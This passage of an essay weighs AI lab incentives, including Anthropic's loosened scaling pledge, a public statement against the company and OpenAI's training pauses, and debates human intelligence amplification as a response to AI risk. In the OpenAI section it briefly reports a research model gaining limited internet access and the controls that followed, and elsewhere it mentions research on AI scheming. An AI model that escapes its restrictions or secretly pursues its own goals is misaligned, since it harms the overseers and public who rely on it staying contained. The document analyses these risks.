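Williams and Freund first disliked the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model. They became more positive after studying it, because they had doubted that the company would ever really pause and preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development,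 and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen them further. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended reversing "backsliding on pause commitments".

A decline in ability can't explain the change, since Anthropic was gaining talented staff faster than its main rivals. Its leaders may have been right that pausing alone would do no good. If so, they were responding to what other companies and governments did, and hiring more brilliant or more cautious staff would not have made a unilateral pause more useful.

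Anthropic has continued to favour a pause that includes its rivals. The Next Web notes that the company called for one in the first half of 2026, within months of weakening its own pledge. Critics called this inconsistent, but under the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories argue that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its pledges. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

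More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including three Fields Medal winners, several advocates of a halt to AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the survey about extinction, also signed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

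Members of such a varied group can agree about Anthropic while disagreeing about AI. Some fear human extinction, while others want openly available models or dislike seeing so much power in one company. A few run AI businesses. Their number is therefore good evidence that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence that its models are more dangerous than its rivals'. According to the statement, those rivals have joined the same race.

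Amodei defended Anthropic before ringing the opening bell at the stock exchange the next day. He said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned earlier, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). After his resignation, a spokesperson said in September that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company also pointed to its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

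Both sides could be right. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most of their competitors do, and the company may still build dangerous systems because it doesn't want to fall behind.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did what a laboratory wouldn't do according to the payoff table. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

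The second pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI was back near the top of the rankings by mid-November. Pausing alone evidently doesn't always make a company lose its position. The first pause came soon after the July letter from AI companies' employees, so staff may have made it harder for the company to carry on without pausing.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that escapes its restrictions can damage the company that built it, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, before it harms anyone else. In the table's terms, the company bore enough of the danger to make a short pause worthwhile. Stopping for months to guard against a future system that might endanger the world is much harder, because the company would bear most of the loss and its rivals would share the benefit. OpenAI's pauses show that a laboratory can stop alone to fix a specific fault, but they provide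 little evidence that it would keep a promise like the one Anthropic dropped.

### Who sets the rewards?

The argument from rewards can make people sound more passive than they are. Some researchers accept much less money to work at universities or non-profits, and most MATS alumni stay in safety. They are easy to miss when nine-figure pay offers get so much attention. Even as a minority, they would prove the argument wrong if they were numerous enough, and good enough, to solve the safety problems in time.

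People also design the incentives. Anthropic's first scaling policy pushed its staff to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. By March 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the idea. A few people thus changed what a whole industry had to do, unless the change would have happened anyway, as Dubach suspects.

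Designing good rules takes ability. Writing Anthropic's policy required predicting which dangers would appear, how well anyone could measure them and how governments would react. The last two predictions were too hopeful. More technical talent might have produced better tests, but predicting how governments would react required a different skill.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the AI safety movement lacks that skill. In a 2024 talk to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, he said the movement first developed its ideas, then founded organisations, and now influences governments and the whole AI industry. He said a movement that gets regulation wrong can do enormous harm, whereas a start-up that fails only goes bankrupt. He compared the AI safety movement to environmentalism, which he blames for making climate change worse by blocking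 nuclear power.

Ngo therefore wants more "sociopolitical thinking", by which he means looking for the deep forces that drive political change. He emphasised that technology lets talented people affect far more of the world than before, because one engineer's change can reach a billion users, and that bureaucracy makes it harder for anyone to act. In his view, people who worry most about the power technology gives individuals fear that AI will let terrorists or reckless companies cause havoc, so they want central control. People who worry most about bureaucracy fear that a few officials or companies will use AI to control everyone, so they want to spread power out. Each side's remedy can worsen the danger the other side fears, so Ngo wants checks and balances closer to those of a constitution than to those of an ordinary safety agency.

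His distinction helps explain why a pause is hard to arrange. An authority strong enough to stop every laboratory could also abuse its power, so people who agree that AI is dangerous may still oppose such an authority. But sociopolitical thinking is hard to check, and Ngo warned his audience that he was well outside his expertise. He used America's faster economic growth as evidence that regulation had held Europe back, but a reader replied that most of the difference came from population. America's economy grew by 55 percent between 2000 and 2022 and the European Union's by 35 percent. If America's population had grown by 5 percent, as the EU's did, instead of 20 percent, its economy would have grown by about 36 percent (1.55 / 1.20 × 1.05). Thinking about politics on this scale also brings slow and ambiguous feedback, as safety research does, which may put able people off.

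Safety researchers also have status incentives. Many of them live near one another in London or around San Francisco, get their money from a few connected donors, and publish on websites their community runs. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns that such a small group can mistake agreement for truth. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to safety rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the wider field. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the work of scientists 50 years ago who wanted to believe that apes could learn language.

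Safety researchers who don't publish in mainstream venues have practical reasons. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says three months in advanced AI is like three years elsewhere. Overworked academics also increasingly leave their reviewing to ChatGPT. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in these venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. But moving more gifted people into safety won't produce independent judgement if their grants, jobs and friendships all depend on the same few people.

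## Would adding more highly intelligent people now help or harm?

Supporters of human intelligence amplification (HIA) want to create many more gifted people than any laboratory could recruit. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment for about a decade, envisions gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. He thinks the most likely method is reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents choose some of their future children's genes. Most people on both sides of this debate agree that AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether smarter people would be more likely to prevent the catastrophe or to cause it.

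### The hope for abler researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to make gold. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will survive to try again if the builders of a superintelligent system are wrong about its goals.

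They therefore want people who can get it right the first time. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting an idea to work when it won't. The experiments on myside bias don't support this hope, because more able students favoured their own side about as much as less able students did. But nobody has tested people as able as those Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so the experiments can't rule out that such people would be less biased.

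Enhanced people would also share everyone else's emotions and basic motives, which an AI might not. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and giving them a well-designed institution to work in. Their page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that such people might reduce the danger even if they failed to solve alignment. They might design better treaties, or advance medicine so quickly that fewer people saw a reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

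All of this depends on stopping AI development first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even many enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and probably couldn't succeed during a race.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument for HIA uses the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to expose status quo bias. Under this test, someone who opposes increasing a trait should either argue that decreasing it would be good or explain why the present level is best. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that making humanity less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI and that the present level is unlikely to be the safest possible, so more intelligence would probably help.

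Some critics may accept the reversal and say that dangerous AI would be further off if the thousand ablest AI engineers were less able. Others can explain why the present level of ability might be the safest. Benson-Tilsen gives one such explanation in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he lists objections to his own position. Laws, professional norms and public debate have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could weaken society's ability to regulate dangerous technology, even if a world that had always had abler people would be safer. It is therefore fair to expect critics to answer the test, but the test can't show that they are wrong.

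### Harm is easier than help

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. He thinks building an AI that causes havoc likewise takes less understanding than building one that benefits humanity. People can also learn to build powerful AI by trial and error, but they may get only one attempt at controlling it. Extra brainpower should therefore help good projects most, because they depend on working things out in advance.

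In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu start from almost the same premise but are more worried. They point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which gives more people destructive power. They argue that enhancement makes the world more dangerous in that respect, unless people also become morally better.

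The two conclusions are easier to reconcile given what people can already do. Governments already have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people, so more ability would add little to that danger and might add a lot to the defences. But nobody has yet built superintelligent AI. More ability would bring forward both the dangerous system and the means of controlling it, and if building the system takes less understanding than controlling it, the system will tend to come first. Benson-Tilsen's premise therefore helps his case only if extra ability speeds up the harder task more than the easier one.

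*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his 2014 book's argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists cognitive enhancement as both a possible path to superintelligence and a way to prepare for it, because abler people might be better at solving the control problem. Bostrom's general principle is to slow down technologies that endanger humanity's existence and speed up those that protect it. HIA could both endanger and protect it, so applying the principle requires estimating which effect is larger.

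His book also distinguishes dangers that accumulate over time, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a particular transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. If everything sped up equally, humanity would spend less time exposed to dangers of the first kind, like nuclear war, before it had better tools for dealing with them. A long pause would lengthen that exposure. If, for illustration, the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war were 0.3 percent a year, a five-year pause would add about 1.5 percentage points of risk.

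### Would abler researchers see the danger?

Benson-Tilsen thinks it might be better if even the people leading capabilities research were more intelligent, because most of them don't want to die. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood may be frightened by the first thousand cases of a new disease, when other people see only a small number. He expects more intelligent researchers to see just as quickly that they couldn't monitor or shut down an AI that was improving itself.

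He accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks they find it harder when a danger feels close and concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it feel that way. People recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, although they can't see the virus, because they know how it spreads. He adds that AI researchers can now dismiss a warning by telling themselves that the critic is less clever or knows less about AI. They would find that harder if a large number of obviously smarter and better-informed people nearly all gave the same warning.

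This argument assumes that the danger is real. If LeCun is right that engineers will make AI safe gradually, more intelligent people should recognize that, and they would have good reason to build AI faster. The argument also assumes that highly intelligent people would come to agree, but Hinton and LeCun still disagree. The reader who argued that strategic competence depends little on intelligence would expect the new geniuses to be as divided, or as uninterested, as today's.

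### Where would the ability go?

Even newcomers who saw the danger might find more to do in capabilities research. In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that capabilities researchers can always find a problem by looking at what current systems do badly, and can quickly tell whether a fix works. They can combine a new training method with many networks and data sets, so one idea leads to several others. Alignment researchers can't yet study the systems that worry them most. They often make progress by learning why a kind of solution can't work, which narrows the search but gives other people less to build on.

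The absence of feedback makes foresight more valuable, which Benson-Tilsen counts in favour of HIA, but it also makes foresight harder to recognise and reward, which counts against HIA. Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that rewards favour capabilities work by saying that changing what society rewards is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but the newcomers would have to choose their careers while the old rewards were still in place.

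Regulation might also fall behind. Legislators need time to understand a danger and negotiate over it, and campaigners need to explain existing arguments to a great many people. A few brilliant newcomers wouldn't speed up much of that work. Companies could also recruit the newcomers to lobby against restrictions.

Yudkowsky (2013) made a related argument about economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI means friendly AI). He argued that general progress favours unsafe AI because safety research depends more on insights that build on one another, so it is harder to divide among extra people, and because unsafe AI gains more from raw computing power. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, disputes his conclusion in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* points to an interview in which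 Christiano appears to reject the premise that safety research is harder to divide. That premise looks weaker for much of today's safety work, such as testing filters or looking for deception in existing models, which many teams can do at once. It is more plausible for theoretical work on controlling systems that don't exist yet.

### Two speeds and a pause

If a safety solution is further away than dangerous AI, newcomers would have to speed up safety research more than capabilities research for the solution to arrive first. Suppose that, at the current pace, dangerous AI is 10 years away and a safety solution is 12 years away. If newcomers speed up capabilities research by 20 percent, dangerous AI arrives in about 8.3 years (10/1.2). The safety solution then arrives first only if safety research speeds up by more than 44 percent (12/8.33 = 1.44).

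| Effect of the newcomers | Dangerous AI | Safety solution | Years of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 years | 12 years | 2 |
| Both 20% faster | 8.3 years | 10 years | 1.7 |
| Capabilities 20% faster, safety 10% faster | 8.3 years | 10.9 years | 2.6 |
| Capabilities 20% faster, safety 50% faster | 8.3 years | 8 years | None |
| Capabilities 20% faster, safety no faster, five-year pause | 13.3 years | 12 years | None |

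In a wide range of cases, the newcomers shorten the period of exposure even though dangerous AI still comes first. That range starts once safety research speeds up by more than about 16 percent. Benson-Tilsen points out in the second essay that an equal speed-up wouldn't help alignment win the race. That is true in the table, but an equal speed-up would still cut the exposure by four months. Shorter exposure is a benefit if the danger builds up year by year, but not if any exposure at all would be fatal.

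A pause can matter more than the speed of either safety research or AI development. In the last row, the newcomers do nothing for safety research and make dangerous AI arrive sooner, but the safety solution still comes first because they also help bring about a five-year pause. They might do that by persuading governments or by inventing a way for rival countries to check that nobody is cheating.

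But to compensate for such one-sided help, they would have to make a pause much more likely. If a five-year pause has a 10 percent chance without them, the expected exposure is 1.8 years (90 percent of 2). With them, the exposure if there is no pause is about 3.7 years, so the chance of a pause must rise above 51 percent to reduce the expected exposure. Someone who cares only about whether the safety solution comes first would accept any rise above 10 percent. If the newcomers speed up both kinds of research by 20 percent, expected exposure falls even if the chance of a pause stays the same. If they frighten rival countries into refusing a pause, they could do harm even while improving safety research.

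Some AI research might also continue during a pause. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes research that uses huge data centres from more theoretical work on new kinds of AI, which people can do with ordinary computers and governments would struggle to detect. If such work kept capabilities advancing at a quarter of their usual speed, a five-year pause would delay dangerous AI by only three years and nine months. In the last row of the table, dangerous AI would then arrive one month after the safety solution instead of 16 months.

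Because chips are scarce, newcomers might speed up safety research more than capabilities research. With fixed compute, equal weights on compute and researchers, and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them, 44 percent more researchers would raise effort in capabilities research by only 20 percent. If safety research needed only people, the same increase would speed it up by 44 percent, exactly enough to draw level. This calculation ignores the waste from people working in parallel, which may be worse in safety. Safety researchers also need chips, as Leike's team found at OpenAI. But if capabilities research depends heavily on compute while alignment is held back by a lack of ideas, extra researchers have an advantage in alignment that the arguments about feedback and rewards leave out.

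### A few unprecedented people or many very able ones

Benson-Tilsen's second essay also suggests that alignment would gain most from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research would gain from many who are merely very able. This fits the idea that some alignment problems have to be solved in sequence. Suppose eight of the 12 years of safety work have to be done in sequence, and the other four can be divided among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers cuts the total only to 10 years, and reaching the 8.3 years needed to draw level in the example takes 12 times the original number. But if abler researchers complete every step one and a half times as fast, the original number can finish in eight years.

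People may also need a minimum level of ability to make any real progress on alignment. In that case, hiring many people just below that level would produce more proposals that look convincing but don't work. Yudkowsky and Soares's hope depends on people above it. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) instead thinks the world mainly needs higher average intelligence to carry out existing ideas. Another says that reducing children's exposure to lead can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen calls that a fantastic intervention if true, but says he mainly wants more people of very high ability.

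The size of the IQ gain would affect how many of the people a large programme produced were extraordinary rather than very able. Among a million children whose IQs follow a bell curve with an average of 100, about 1,350 would score above 145 and probably none above 175. Raising everyone's score by 15 points would put about 23,000 above 145 but only about 32 above 175, or roughly one in 700 of that group. Raising it by 45 points would put 500,000 above 145 and about 23,000 above 175, or roughly one in 22. Tests can't measure scores as high as 175 reliably, and the relation between such scores and scientific achievement is unknown, so these numbers illustrate only the shape of the curve.

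Extraordinary people could also speed up capabilities. Benson-Tilsen expects theoretical AI research to gain a lot from them, because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money, and eight people were enough to develop the transformer. The effect of a small group would depend on a few personal choices. If each of ten such people had an 80 percent chance of joining capabilities research, there would be an 11 percent chance that all ten would do so. With thousands of people, the outcome would follow general incentives much more closely.

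It therefore matters who gets the enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a selected team of altruistic people in a carefully designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that HIA would be available to everyone, because he considers restricting it impractical and morally fraught. His version is fairer, but it loses the selection by character that theirs relies on, unless institutions later select a team from among the enhanced.

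An exceptional group would also be hard to check. Its members might grow up together and share the same blind spots, and everyone else might trust them too much. When Baig and colleagues asked experienced safety researchers to judge proposals, the researchers agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict before they discussed them. They would presumably find it even harder to judge the work of people much more capable than themselves.

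### Would better morals help?

Persson and Savulescu propose countering the danger of ability without wisdom with moral bioenhancement, which uses drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think education alone is too slow, because people often know what is right but don't want it enough to do it. They argue that morality has advanced much less than technology since the time of Confucius and Socrates.

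The philosopher John Harris replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement. He also accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement is perfect, which they deny. They suspect that technological progress has been bad on the whole ever since it gave people the means to destroy all life, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. But they want to pursue both kinds of enhancement, because finding a method of moral enhancement will take a great deal of science, which cognitive enhancement might speed up. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, develop this into an objection, arguing that delaying cognitive enhancement would threaten moral enhancement too.

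Some evidence suggests that intelligence and peace can rise together. The science writer Ronald Bailey, in Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, notes that England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 recently, and that Americans' average IQ scores rose by about 22 points between 1932 and 2002 while deaths in war declined worldwide. These trends have many other possible causes. Persson and Savulescu also have a good reply, because their concern is rare events. The average person can become more peaceful while the damage one violent person can do grows much faster.

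Altruism may not be the trait that AI developers lack. Persson and Savulescu concentrate on malicious people, but most people who build AI intend no harm, and a more altruistic engineer who expected AI to cure diseases might work on it harder. Altruism would help with the race between laboratories. In the payoff table for two companies, a company that continues lowers its own score by 4 points and its rival's by another 4. A company that cared equally about both would count all 8 points and see no overall gain in taking the prize from its rival, so it would pause. But altruism would have this effect only if the company didn't also believe that the world would be safer if it won, and OpenAI's founders believed something very similar.

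Someone would also have to decide which morals to enhance. A commenter on *New cause area* suggests offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement, but admits that this raises questions about paternalism. Benson-Tilsen wants to forbid governments from forcing people to have particular personality traits, and says he would oppose refining a genetic score for obedience. He also notes that personality is much harder to predict from genes than intelligence is, so the ability to raise IQ would probably come first.

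### The children would arrive late

Timing is the most serious practical objection to HIA. A commenter on *New cause area* estimates that a child enhanced today wouldn't be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks 15 to 20 is possible, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Even on his figures, a child born in 2027 would start research between 2042 and 2047. Parents also can't yet buy the large gains in intelligence he wants. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), he was still inviting scientists to propose projects on basic problems such as chromosome engineering.

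Advanced AI may arrive before children born now have grown up. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects AGI in 5 to 20 years, and notes that Altman and Amodei talk about shorter periods. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed that the world's major powers agree to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even that delay would be too short, because a child born in 2027 would be only 13.

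Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be very confident that AI of this kind will arrive within 15 years. He agrees that a pause is the top priority, but says humanity will still need a way out of the danger afterwards. He estimates that if work now brought strong HIA in 40 years instead of 50, it would cut the risk to humanity's existence by about one percentage point.

That estimate depends heavily on when one expects AI. The ten years gained matter only if dangerous AI would arrive between the 40th and 50th years. If its chance of arriving is the same every year, with even odds within 15 years, it has about a 6 percent chance of arriving in that decade. The enhanced people would then need roughly a one-in-six chance of preventing disaster to produce the one-percentage-point benefit he estimates. With even odds within five years, the chance of arrival in that decade falls to 0.3 percent,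 so HIA couldn't produce that much benefit even if it always worked. A long and reliable pause would make the case for HIA much stronger, because it would make a late arrival far more likely.

The harms could come much sooner than the benefits. In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen warns that AI companies might hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them, and that countries without HIA might race to build AI to avoid being overtaken. An international quarrel over HIA could also make an agreement on AI harder to reach. Some commenters on *New cause area* object to the whole subject because of the history of eugenics. One warns that people who saw themselves as genetically superior would mistreat those they saw as inferior. Benson-Tilsen hopes to prevent this by making the technology cheap and available to everyone, and by developing it first in a liberal democracy, but he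 admits that questions remain about how society could use it well.

Another commenter would build a safe AI first, then use it to develop HIA. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related plan to have AI do the alignment research, because they think that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous and that nobody could check its answer.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults could choose it for themselves. But Benson-Tilsen considers the known ideas for doing this speculative, hard to speed up and in some cases potentially dangerous. So for the next decade or more, the only practical way to add highly intelligent people to AI is to recruit people already alive. Recruiters can ask them what they want to work on, and funders can pay for safety jobs that would otherwise not exist.
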